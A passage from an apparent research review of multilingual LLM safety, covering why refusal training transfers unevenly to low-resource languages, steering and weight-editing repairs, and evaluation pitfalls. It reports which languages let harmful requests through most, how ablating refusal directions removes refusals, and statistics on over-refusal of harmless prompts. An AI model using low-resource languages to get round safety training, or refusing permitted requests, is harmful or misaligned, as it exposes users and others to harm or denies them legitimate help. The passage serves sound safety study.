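A neuron's activation depends on the product of its key vector and h, so the overlap argument applies here too. If the argument is right, detoxification should work best in languages whose activations resemble English ones. Li and colleagues measured resemblance by how often they could match a sentence to its English translation from the activations alone. This accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, and they also had the least pretraining text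 of the 17 languages. But the languages that improved most were Germanic and Romance, so the correlation could reflect the amount of pretraining text, closeness to English, or both.

### When the gap appears

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) compared versions of Llama-2-7B before and after safety training. They translated English safety data into nine other languages so that all ten had the same amount of data. Five of the languages were high-resource and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu), as classified by a translation project. The table gives the harmful rate, which leaves out irrelevant answers.

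| Version of Llama-2-7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Trained on sample answers | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

The gap in refusal rates between languages appears during safety training, but pretraining may still contribute to it. Before safety training, a model refuses almost nothing in any language, so any differences in how well it represents each language wouldn't show up in its refusals.

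The two stages are harder to separate in newer models. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) ran MultiJail on checkpoints from several stages of training. The table shows the share of prompts that received unsafe answers.

| Checkpoint | English | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-v1.5, pretrained | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Apertus-v1.5, after sample answers | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
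| Apertus-v1.5, final | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5, pretrained | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5, final | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Olmo-3, after sample answers | 0.0% | 10.4% | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| Olmo-3, final | 0.6% | 6.8% | 8.9% | 6.0% |

The pretrained Apertus-v1.5 and Qwen3.5 already gave very few unsafe answers, and most of those were in low-resource languages. Apertus-v1.5 refused 29.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest at this stage, so it had learned to refuse. Perhaps its pretraining text contained refusals by other chatbots, or its developers added instruction data late in pretraining.

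The last stage of Apertus-v1.5's training cut unsafe answers by about three quarters in medium-resource languages but by only a quarter in low-resource ones. This would fit with training reaching low-resource languages less well, but the drop in those languages was about ten answers out of 945. Olmo-3 instead has a wide gap between English and all other languages, and low-resource languages do no worse than other non-English languages.

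### Is pretraining the underlying cause?

Shen and colleagues suspect that the problem starts with too little text in low-resource languages during pretraining. The gap between languages appeared even though their safety data were balanced. Training on a single low-resource language didn't help even in that language. Their reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages. In low-resource languages it did so 49.4% of the time, which is no better than chance, so it couldn't train the model to refuse the right requests in those languages.

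Poor translation could also explain all of this evidence. The team translated the training data by machine, so the models may have been learning from garbled examples in Kamba or Igbo.

The most direct test applied the same safety training to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource languages (68.2% against 70.6%) and high-resource ones, so the extra pretraining left the gap between them at 13.2 points.

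Later results are also evidence against the claim that safety training barely works in low-resource languages. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), models trained in Hausa on sample refusals and then with DPO refused every harmful test prompt and 11% of harmless ones. However, 94–95% of the refusals scored as low quality on an automatic measure. A model can evidently learn when to refuse in Hausa without learning to write good refusals.

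There is better evidence that pretraining can affect later safety training in general. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the data from the final part of pretraining. After training on sample answers, all six refused harmful requests at similar rates, but those rates diverged after the same DPO training. The models already differed before DPO, but the differences did not show in their behaviour. The tests used English benchmarks, so they don't show that a shortage of Yoruba text has the same effect.

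None of these experiments varies one language's share of the pretraining text while keeping the safety training fixed. The evidence that scarce text causes the unevenness is therefore mostly correlational, and languages with little text on the web also tend to have worse machine translation, more tokens per word and fewer safety examples. Developers seldom disclose how many safety examples they use in each language. Meta, for instance, didn't publish the language mix of Llama 2's safety data.

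### Training in one language and testing in another

Krasnodębska and colleagues varied the language of the safety data directly. They started with Llama models that other developers had altered to stop refusing, then used DPO on this data to restore refusal. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The team calls Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian low-resource, though these have far more web text than Yoruba.

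| Training languages | Examples | 8B, high | 8B, low | 70B, high | 70B, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. In the 70B model, it still left a clear gap between languages. Training on examples in all twelve languages nearly closed that gap, but it also used twelve times as many examples.

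The experiment probably makes transfer look easier than it is. These models had already been through safety training, and removing refusal may have left most of the mechanism in place for DPO to reconnect. The 8B model also often answered in the wrong language after English-only training, and an English refusal of a Slovenian request counts as safe.

The team then trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Safety training transferred well between closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, as the overlap argument predicts. But transfer also depended on direction. Training on English cut the rate of harmful answers in Latvian from 53.9% to 6.2%, while training on Latvian cut the rate in English only from 74.7% to 35.0%. Training on Latvian left the Latvian rate at 8.1%, slightly higher than training on English did.

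The simple version of the overlap argument can't explain this asymmetry, because r(en)·r(x) is the same in both directions. The asymmetry also appears in safety classifiers. *CREST* (2025) trained separate classifiers on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi and tested them in 15 languages of the Indian subcontinent. The Hindi classifier transferred best and the Sindhi one worst.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, offer a possible reason. Their English-trained reward models were 0.2 to 4.5 points better at judging safety answers in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese than reward models trained in those languages. Training in English also changed the model's existing representations least, and training in Korean changed them most. If learning from Latvian examples requires larger changes to a model, those changes may damage the features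 that would carry the lesson to English. However, Hong's team translated all the non-English data by machine, so poorer translations could also explain the result.

Adding a few languages to training can also help the languages left out. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues trained Aya 23 on preferences with 50,000 prompts, either all in English or split among five languages. In languages that neither version had trained on, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's up to 54.9% of the time with five languages and 46.3% with English alone. This measures general answer quality, but Neuwinger and colleagues found broad transfer for refusal as well. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety data in 44 languages and tested it on translations of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Unsafe answers fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the training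 languages and from 16.0% to 2.1% in 16 others.

Some languages improved much less than the average suggests. In Apertus-8B, the same training cut the rate of unsafe answers from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba, one of the training languages, but only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, which was not one of them.

### Why toxicity may transfer better than refusal

Part of the difference comes from the choice of languages. Li and colleagues tested only high- and mid-resource languages because their automatic toxicity scorer didn't support others. English-only refusal training also transfers fairly well to similar languages, as the Llama experiments show. Refusal fails most strikingly in languages like Zulu, for which none of these studies measured detoxification.

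But the choice of training languages may not fully explain the unevenness. Krasnodębska and colleagues also ran two toxicity benchmarks on their models. Every training mix lowered the toxicity rate from about 20% to below 5%, and the language of the examples made little difference. Language mattered more for refusal in the 70B model, where the rate of harmful answers in the low group ranged from 0.8% to 9.1%. Toxicity started lower, so it had less room to vary.

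Detoxification is also simpler to learn than refusal. Li's team lowered the activations of 36 neurons for every prompt, so the model didn't need to detect whether a prompt was harmful. Less toxic text is acceptable in reply to any request. A model that refuses every request is useless, so refusal training has to connect the response to a harm signal that the model can recognise in each language. This explanation fits the results, but no study has tested it by training the same model on both behaviours with matched data in Yoruba or Zulu.

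### Swahili and other exceptions

In tests by Ifebi and colleagues, Swahili was much less safe than Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, the other languages in its tier, despite having a similar amount of text. This suggests that the amount of text alone doesn't determine safety. Ifebi and colleagues take this as evidence that fluency and safety can develop separately during training.

Some of the anomaly comes from how the languages were grouped. Swahili is low-resource and Hindi is medium-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs. But moving Swahili down a tier doesn't remove the anomaly in Qwen. Qwen complied with 96% of harmful requests in Swahili, compared with 90% in Scottish Gaelic and 75% in Yoruba.

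Other models show no such problem. Gemma refuses most harmful requests in Swahili, and in Neuwinger's HarmBench tests, before the extra training, Swahili was close to the average for languages other than English:

| Model | Unsafe answers in Swahili | Average outside English |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 15.9% |

Swahili's position therefore depends on the model. A property of the language itself should affect every model, so this variation suggests a cause in how developers trained each one, such as how much Swahili they included and at which stage.

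More text in a language may also have opposite effects on safety, because it helps a model recognise a harmful request but also helps it write a usable answer. In the same tests, Llama gave unsafe answers to 30.7% of requests in Korean and 29.2% in Turkish, but only 8.4% in Maltese and 4.6% in Irish, which have far less text on the web. A model could be most dangerous in a language that it knows well enough to answer in but that overlaps too little with English for the safety training to carry over.

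## Repairs inside the model and what they show about the cause

A repair can help show why a model failed. If the model represents the harm in a Swahili request too weakly to trigger a refusal, strengthening or recalibrating that signal should be enough to make it refuse. If the signal is missing, the model first has to learn to detect harm in Swahili requests.

If recalibration succeeds, that is fairly clear evidence that the model already had a signal to recalibrate. Successful training on examples of Swahili refusals is harder to interpret, because it would help whether the signal was weak or absent. When recalibration works only partly, researchers can examine the requests the model still answers to find out what else is wrong.

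### Recalibrating the harm signal

Aziz and colleagues designed a repair that leaves the model's weights alone. A small classifier decides whether a request is harmful, and the activations are then changed to suit the decision. The method has five steps:

1. At one layer, the team computes a harmfulness direction for each of ten high-resource languages, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts per language.
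2. They find ten directions at right angles to each other that span the same space. An activation's scores along these directions, z₁ to z₁₀, replace its several thousand original numbers.
3. They fit a logistic regression, which combines the ten scores into one: g = w₁z₁ + … + w₁₀z₁₀ + c.
4. They choose a threshold τ and treat a request as harmful if g is above it. One version uses only high-resource examples, while the other adds 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language.
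5. When a request is above the threshold, they add the pooled high-resource direction to its activations. When it is below, they ablate that direction.

The strength of the addition also comes from the high-resource languages:

λ = upper quartile of harmful scores − lower quartile of harmless scores.

This push is large. In the earlier invented example, English harmful requests scored 8 on average and harmless ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1, so λ = 8.67 − 1.33 ≈ 7.3. Adding λ would move a harmful request in the weaker language from 4.5 to 11.8, far above the refusal threshold of 5.

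According to the paper's main text, τ is the threshold that works best on the target-language examples, but in the algorithm listing it is fitted to all the training examples together. The 64 target-language examples make up less than 2% of the combined set, so they would hardly change a threshold fitted to it. They had a large effect on Llama, which suggests that the main text is right.

The table shows average refusal of harmful requests, then of harmless requests, in the six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier steering methods that the team adapted to the same data, including the 64 target-language examples.

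| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 28.8% / 13.5% | 70.3% / 10.1% | 32.5% / 5.9% | 43.9% / 9.8% |
| Classifier, high-resource data only | 55.1% / 16.4% | 84.3% / 8.7% | 24.3% / 5.2% | 54.5% / 10.1% |
| Classifier with target-language examples | 62.7% / 20.2% | 90.8% / 11.3% | 48.0% / 6.5% | 67.2% / 12.7% |
| CAST | 28.9% / 13.6% | 74.2% / 11.2% | 52.5% / 30.0% | 51.9% / 18.3% |
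| AdaSteer | 34.2% / 22.9% | 55.7% / 47.9% | 88.8% / 87.5% | 59.6% / 52.8% |

Qwen and Gemma improved a great deal without any examples in the target language, but Llama refused fewer harmful requests than before. Llama probably got worse because harmful requests score lower in these languages, so a threshold from the high-resource languages classes many of them as harmless. The method then removes the direction that might have made the model refuse.

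Adding the target-language examples raised Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 24.3% to 48.0%, and on harmless prompts by only about one point. Both versions use the same ten directions, so the extra examples can only have changed how the classifier uses them. This is some of the best evidence that part of Llama's problem is a signal that has shifted rather than one that is missing.

It is less certain that the signal is about harm. Balani and Panda showed that PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless prompts differ in wording, which makes them easy to separate. Aziz's team also tested the classifiers on harmful prompts from MultiJail and IndoSafety, but took the harmless prompts for those tests from PolyRefuse. A classifier that relied partly on wording or topic could still do well on all these tests.

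### Why pushing every prompt causes over-refusal

CAST also steers selectively, adding its vector only when a prompt's activation is similar enough to a separate "condition" vector. On average, it did not improve selectivity, measured as the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. This difference was 33.6 percentage points with CAST and 34.0 in the unmodified models. CAST barely changed Qwen's refusal rates, and it raised Llama's by similar amounts on harmful and harmless prompts.

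AdaSteer uses one direction for refusal and another for harmfulness, and computes a separate strength for each from the prompt's activation. Its selectivity was only 6.8 points. On Llama it made the model refuse nearly everything. A shift in the activations of low-resource prompts could lead AdaSteer to compute the wrong strengths.

A more basic problem is that adding the same amount to every prompt moves harmless requests as far as harmful ones. In the invented example, harmless requests in the weaker language score 0.5 on average. Adding 7.3 would raise them to 7.8, and the model would refuse almost all of them. The smaller addition of 2.5 that suits this language would still cause over-refusal in English. A classifier avoids this trade-off by limiting the addition to requests that seem harmful.

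*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* describes a method that applies the English refusal direction to the residual stream while the model runs, using no labelled data in the target language. The method restored refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. It had little effect on benign prompts in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the degradation score was below 0.08. But in Llama-3-8B the score reached 1.00, meaning the model refused every benign prompt.

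Replacing the full direction with a single sparse autoencoder feature got the model to answer benign prompts again and made the change to its output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, 3.5 to 7 times smaller. The usual difference-in-means direction probably includes components that push the model toward refusal regardless of the request, and the single feature leaves some of them out.

The method failed in Arabic on all four models, however strong the steering. The paper attributes this to the geometry of the activations, because Qwen refused only 11% of harmful Arabic prompts before steering, so it had plenty of room to improve. But Aziz and colleagues found the same Qwen model refused 82.5% of harmful Arabic requests. A difference this large suggests that the two studies used very different prompts or counted refusals differently. If the anchoring study missed many Arabic refusals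 in its count, steering would appear to fail even if it worked. Wang and colleagues found that removing the English direction suppresses refusal in Arabic, so Arabic seems to share the mechanism.

### Harmful requests that the model still answers

After the classifier-based repair, the model can still answer a harmful request, either because the classifier labelled it harmless or because the classifier flagged it but the added direction didn't stop the model from answering. Aziz and colleagues counted both kinds of failure, using the version with target-language examples.

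| Model | Harmful requests flagged | Flagged requests still answered | Share of remaining failures due to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.6% | 0.6% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 39% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% | 30% | 32% |

Gemma refused nearly every flagged request, so the connection between the harm signal and refusal works in all six languages once the signal is strong enough. This fits the weak-signal explanation well.

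A weak harm signal can't easily explain the remaining failures in Qwen and Llama. The addition should lift a typical harmful request well above the usual English score, yet Qwen still answered 30% of the flagged requests and Llama 39%. In these languages, the later layers may respond less to the direction, or refusal may also depend on something else. Some of the answers may also be too garbled to count as refusals, most plausibly Qwen's in Amharic.

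If adding the direction worked as well on the requests the classifier missed as on those it flagged, a perfect classifier would raise refusal of harmful requests to about 70% in Qwen and 61% in Llama. A separate test without the classifier gave similar figures. When the team added the direction to every harmful prompt in IndoSafety, Qwen refused 71.5% of them, up from 6.0%, and Llama refused 62.4%, up from 16.2%. Gemma refused 92.7%.

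The balance also varies between languages. In Qwen, the classifier accounts for 89% of the remaining failures in Burmese but only 23% in Amharic and 29% in Swahili. The Swahili figure is more surprising, because probes separate harmful from harmless Swahili requests well in Qwen. Qwen answered about 31% of all harmful Swahili requests even though they had been flagged and pushed toward refusal. Its failures in Swahili therefore seem to involve a weak response to the signal as well as a weak signal.

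Aziz and colleagues' own analysis casts some doubt on their claim that better calibration would fix most of Gemma's remaining failures. The harmful requests that models still answered tended to lie close to the classifier's boundary, but so did the harmless requests that they refused only after the repair. Moving the boundary would therefore correct some errors of one kind and add errors of the other. Reducing both would require activations or directions that better separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

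### When changing only the readout can work

In Ahnouch and Elaachak's analysis, whether a new readout can correct a refusal score depends on the angle θ between the harm direction and the space of activation changes that come from switching language. If θ is above zero, a readout can ignore language, but it must have length 1/sin θ, so it amplifies noise by a factor of 2 at 30° and about 57 at 1°. The paper compares three artificial cases in which language had the same effect on the original score. Choosing a better readout reduced that effect by 71% when the angle was large, by 13% when it was very small, and not at all when it was zero. The only test outside these artificial cases used a multilingual sentence encoder and harmless news sentences. There, the best readout reduced the effect by 7% in the languages used to find it and 13% in others. The analysis identifies θ as the quantity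 to measure, but it doesn't establish which case applies to Yoruba or Amharic in a chat model.

### Training the safety pathways

Miao and colleagues repaired models by updating only the weights of neurons in the English safety pathway. These weights make up 0.46% of the parameters in Gemma-2-9B, 0.59% in Qwen3-8B and 0.71% in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers translated harmful English requests and safe replies into other languages and trained on all the versions together.

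The team explains why this could help other languages with a version of the overlap argument. If g(en) and g(x) are the gradients of the training loss for English and language x, restricted to the shared pathway, then one small step changes the loss in x by about

−η × (g(x)·g(en) + α g(x)·g(x)),

where η is the step size and α is the weight given to the examples in x. The first term depends on how far the two gradients agree. The second always lowers the loss, so examples in x help even if English ones don't. With g(en) = (2, 0), g(x) = (0.5, 1) and α = 1, the terms are 1 and 1.25, so adding examples in x more than doubles the improvement.

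On translated AdvBench prompts, the training cut Llama's rate of harmful answers from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. MultiJail was harder, and the rate on its Bengali prompts fell from 49.5% to 10.8%.

To test whether the choice of neurons matters, the team also trained random pathways of the same size, all the parameters, and a small set of added parameters (LoRA). The table shows the average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail.

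| What the team trained | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9% | 28.1% | 31.9% |
| Random pathways | 9.6% | 26.9% | 9.0% |
| All parameters | 8.7% | 24.5% | 8.9% |
| LoRA | 2.5% | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| English safety pathway | 2.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

In Qwen, only training the safety pathway made much difference. In Llama, training random neurons produced about 85% as much improvement as training the safety pathway, so most of the benefit came from the training examples rather than the choice of neurons. In Gemma, LoRA did just as well as training the safety pathway. The comparison with LoRA and full training is imperfect because the team used a higher learning rate and more passes through the data for those methods.

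Training Gemma's English pathway on English examples alone cut its MultiJail rate from 12.3% to 3.9%. Adding the other languages cut it only a little further, to 2.3%, so most of the repair came from strengthening something the languages already shared.

Training on the other languages made more difference for Qwen, whose MultiJail rate was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% after training on all the languages. It is unclear whether English-only training helped Qwen at all on this benchmark, because the paper gives the unmodified model's rate as 15.2% in this comparison and 28.1% in the one above.

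The team also left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data and tested the model on that language. On average, the MultiJail rate in the missing language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. In Nepali it fell from 13.7% to 2.9%, but in Bengali only from 13.0% to 7.3%. As Neuwinger and colleagues also found, a model can learn to refuse more reliably in a language without being trained on any refusals in it.

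### Editing weights to match English activations

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, first tried amplifying feed-forward neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless English requests. They multiplied the activations of these neurons while the model answered requests in other languages. Harmful answers became less common, but the size of the effect varied widely.

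Low-resource languages shared fewer safety neurons with English. Liang and colleagues conclude that amplification fails in these languages because it enlarges a pattern that points the wrong way. A simpler possibility is that the right neurons barely respond to the request, so their activations stay near zero even when multiplied.

The repair changes the weights so that harmful requests in other languages activate the safety neurons as the English versions do. Suppose a neuron's input on a harmful Bengali request is x = (1, 2), its activation is 0.5 and the English target is 2. The edit Δw must add 1.5, so x·Δw = 1.5. It should also leave the neuron's activation on harmless requests unchanged, so for a harmless input s = (1, 0), s·Δw should be zero. The edit Δw = (0, 0.75) meets both conditions. If the harmless input were (0.5, 1), which is parallel to the harmful one, no edit could meet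 both. The method therefore relies on harmful and harmless activations in the target language pointing in different directions.

With many requests and neurons, the conditions conflict, so the team minimises

‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖SΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²,

where the rows of X and S are the harmful and harmless inputs, D is the gap between the current and target activations, and γ and λ set the penalties for disturbing harmless requests and for making large edits. They also limit the edit to a few independent directions. The problem has an exact solution, so a single calculation replaces training.

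The researchers tested the edit on 313 harmful prompts, machine-translated into each language. They compared it with *MPO* (2025), which trains a model to match its reward gap in other languages to the gap in its dominant language. The reward gap measures how strongly the model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. The table shows the share of prompts that received unsafe answers.

| Model and language | Unmodified | Weight edit | MPO | Both |
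|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Japanese | 12.5% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hebrew | 15.3% | 7.7% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 31.3% | 19.2% | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Japanese | 25.2% | 10.9% | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Hebrew | 12.5% | 14.7% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Bengali | 35.1% | 20.8% | 29.1% | 18.5% |

The edit removed about 40% of the unsafe Bengali answers in both models. Llama gave seven more unsafe answers in Hebrew after the edit, which could be chance. In Bengali, training helped Qwen much more than the edit did, but it helped Llama less than the edit did, so the language itself can't explain the difference. Qwen may also have had to learn something that changing a few neurons' weights couldn't supply.

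In the 1B version of Llama-3.2, edits restricted to 4 independent directions reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 28.3% to 15.4%. Edits with 512 directions reduced it to 16.2%, so whatever this method corrects seems to involve only a few directions.

### Making translations more alike

Consistency training changes the model's representations directly. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training loss that makes the representations of different languages more nearly parallel. The aim is to avoid the cost of collecting good safety data in every language, and developers can include the term in safety training designed for a single language. Bu et al. report that the method improved safety across several model designs and training methods, with limited effect on general ability.

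If languages differ mainly in the direction of their harm signals, making those signals parallel should help English safety training carry over. Even then, a translation's activation could fall below the refusal threshold if it is only half as long as the English one.

### Side effects

The classifier-based repair raised refusals of harmless requests by about three percentage points on average, but by much more in some languages. In Yoruba, Qwen's refusal rate on these requests rose from 39.8% to 48.6%. The method ablates the harmfulness direction whenever the classifier labels a request harmless, so the rate should have fallen if that direction caused the refusals and the classifier was mostly right. Gemma's rate did fall, from 30.4% to 25.6%. The increase in Qwen supports the earlier suggestion that many of its refusals in Yoruba have little to do with harm.

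After pathway tuning, Gemma and Llama refused slightly fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but Qwen's refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 5.6%. Miao and colleagues give one figure per model, which could hide a larger increase in a single language.

Most of these repairs had little effect on tests of knowledge or mathematics. After weight editing, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B's score on multilingual maths problems fell only from 32.0% to 31.6%. But the editing method depends on its reference examples. When Liang and colleagues left out one of the two sets, the small Llama model's maths score fell from 18.6% to 0.1%, and its rate of unsafe answers rose to 68.6%. The classifier-based repair changed scores on Global-MMLU very little, but several of them, including the Amharic score, were near chance to begin with and couldn't fall much further, so the test would miss most damage in those languages.

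The classifier-based repair slowed generation by only 0.7% to 2.2%. But it needs access to the model's activations, and Aziz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee how the model will word a refusal.

An intervention can also change the language of the reply. Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed or amplified safety features during the first tokens of an answer, then checked the language of each line with a language-identification program. Removing the features made some replies drift out of the user's language or become less fluent. The drift was worse where the safety features overlapped more with the features that identify a language. In some transfers between languages with very similar features, the output switched language completely.

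A Hindi speaker might then get a refusal in a language they can't read. Automatic judges could still count that refusal as a success, as they do when a model refuses a Slovenian request in English. The risk of this is probably greatest for edits to the late layers of Llama and Qwen, where the overlap is strongest.

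## Testing safety across languages

Evaluators and red teams (people who probe a model for failures before its release) usually measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. A low refusal rate in Amharic, for example, shows that something is wrong but not what to fix. Aziz and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a model represents harm in a language before choosing a repair.

### A test that can tell the two failures apart

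A test of safety across languages starts with pairs of requests that use nearly the same words, where only one request in each pair is harmful. Ifebi and colleagues had people check that each harmless request kept the length and sentence structure of the harmful one. Evaluators then measure how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests in each language, and check whether its answers make sense. If they can read the model's activations, they also use them to compute a harmfulness score for each request.

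| Harmful refusal | Harmless refusal | Answers | Harmfulness scores | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Coherent | Higher for harmful requests, but lower than in English | The model recognises harm but doesn't act on it |
| Low | Low | Coherent | Similar for both kinds | The model doesn't recognise the harm |
| Low | Low | Garbled or off topic | Similar for both kinds | The model hardly understands the language |
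| High | High | Mostly refusals | Any | The model refuses for reasons unrelated to harm |

Only the harmfulness scores distinguish the first two rows. These scores are useful only if the direction used to compute them influences refusal. Evaluators can check this by ablating the direction in a language where the model refuses reliably.

Checking coherence automatically is difficult. Ifebi and colleagues discarded an answer if a language-identification program found neither the target language nor English, or if the text was very short or had too many invalid characters. Nearly every answer passed, but fluent nonsense would also pass these checks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, gives an example of such nonsense. A model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was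 someone's parent. It invented a film career for him, then switched to English and described where an American actress was born.

Studies also count garbled answers differently. Aziz and colleagues told their judge to treat them as non-refusals, Ifebi and colleagues excluded them, and Koyejo and colleagues treated invalid responses as missing data.

A model can also look safe because it misunderstood the request. Koyejo's team checked for this in the Grok models, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Only 2.2% of the responses showed that the model had misunderstood the prompt. After correcting for these responses, the models were still 6 to 9 percentage points less safe in English than in the low-resource languages.

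### How many prompts a comparison needs

Some language will come last even if a model is equally safe in all of them. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per language, the best and worst languages still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. For ten languages, the expected gap is roughly

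3.08 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true error rate and n is the number of cases per language. With the 315 prompts in MultiJail, this gives about 5 points. The real figure would be somewhat smaller, because a prompt that is hard in one language tends to be hard in its translations too.

Evaluators need about 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones per language to detect a language that is 10 points worse than the rest, and about 800 of each to detect one that is 5 points worse.

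One answer per prompt may also be too few. Koyejo and colleagues collected ten and found that models more often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt in low-resource languages.

### Translation errors

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples of translation errors in exam questions. In a French version, a 14-year-old boy becomes a female patient, which changes the diagnosis. In a Danish one, 200 acres becomes 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. In a safety test, a similar error could make a harmful request harmless, or the reverse.

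Evaluators can compare each translation with its source. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used an automatic judge to do this for translations that had passed earlier checks. The judge classified 99.6% as preserving the intent or the mathematics, and 0.3% of the safety and conversation prompts as milder than the originals. But a judge that is weak in a language may miss translation errors, and only human labels can separate the judge's mistakes from the translator's.

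Another check is to translate the prompts back into English and compare them with the originals, but a low similarity score may come from errors in the second translation. Aziz and colleagues note that a high score doesn't show that a prompt sounds natural, or that speakers of the language would see the same harm in it.

Koyejo and colleagues report that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular MultiJail prompts were in particular languages. But a few severe mistranslations produced some of the largest differences, even though native speakers translated the dataset. Translation errors therefore seem more likely to distort results for individual prompts than averages for whole languages, at least in MultiJail's ten languages.

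If evaluators use only one translation system, they can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of that system's translations, as *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out. Repeating part of the test with a second system would help distinguish the two.

Some evaluators also translate the model's answers into English before judging them, because their judge is less reliable in other languages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), answers in lower-resource languages received the same harm label before and after translation in 72.4% to 94.7% of cases. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), judging translated answers barely changed the average scores, but individual scores before and after translation correlated at only about 0.8. Translating answers before judging them therefore seems more reliable for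 comparing averages than for labelling single answers.

### Judge errors

In their audit of 600 answers, 100 from each low-resource language, Aziz and colleagues found that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human annotators on 92.5%. Most answers weren't refusals, so even a poor judge would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.925 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648) = 0.787.

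A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Raw agreement ranged from 88% in Burmese to 97% in Swahili.

The judge labelled 32 answers as refusals that people did not, and missed 13 real refusals. That is 6.8% of the 473 non-refusals and 10.2% of the 127 refusals. If these error rates hold in general, then

measured refusal = 0.898 × true refusal + 0.068 × (1 − true refusal).

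Correcting for judge error would raise the average harmful refusal rate in low-resource languages only slightly, from 43.9% to about 45%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel. But it would lower the harmless refusal rate from 9.8% to about 4%, so much of the apparent over-refusal in these languages could be judge error. This correction is rough, because the error rates vary between languages and the annotators had machine translations of the answers beside the originals.

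Results also depend on what the judge counts as a refusal. Aziz's team instructed their judge not to count an answer as a refusal if it gave any substantive help, even with a warning. The table shows how Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts changed when they used two other classifiers as judges.

| Judge | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 57.5% | 65.0% |
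| PolyGuard | 95.6% | 95.3% |

Perhaps Llama often gives a warning in Korean and Japanese and then helps anyway, and PolyGuard counts the warning as a refusal. Whatever the reason, Llama's apparent weakness in these two languages depends heavily on the judge. The result for low-resource languages is more robust. PolyGuard doesn't support them, but in the four that Qwen3Guard covers, switching to Qwen3Guard changed each model's average refusal rate on harmful prompts by less than four points.

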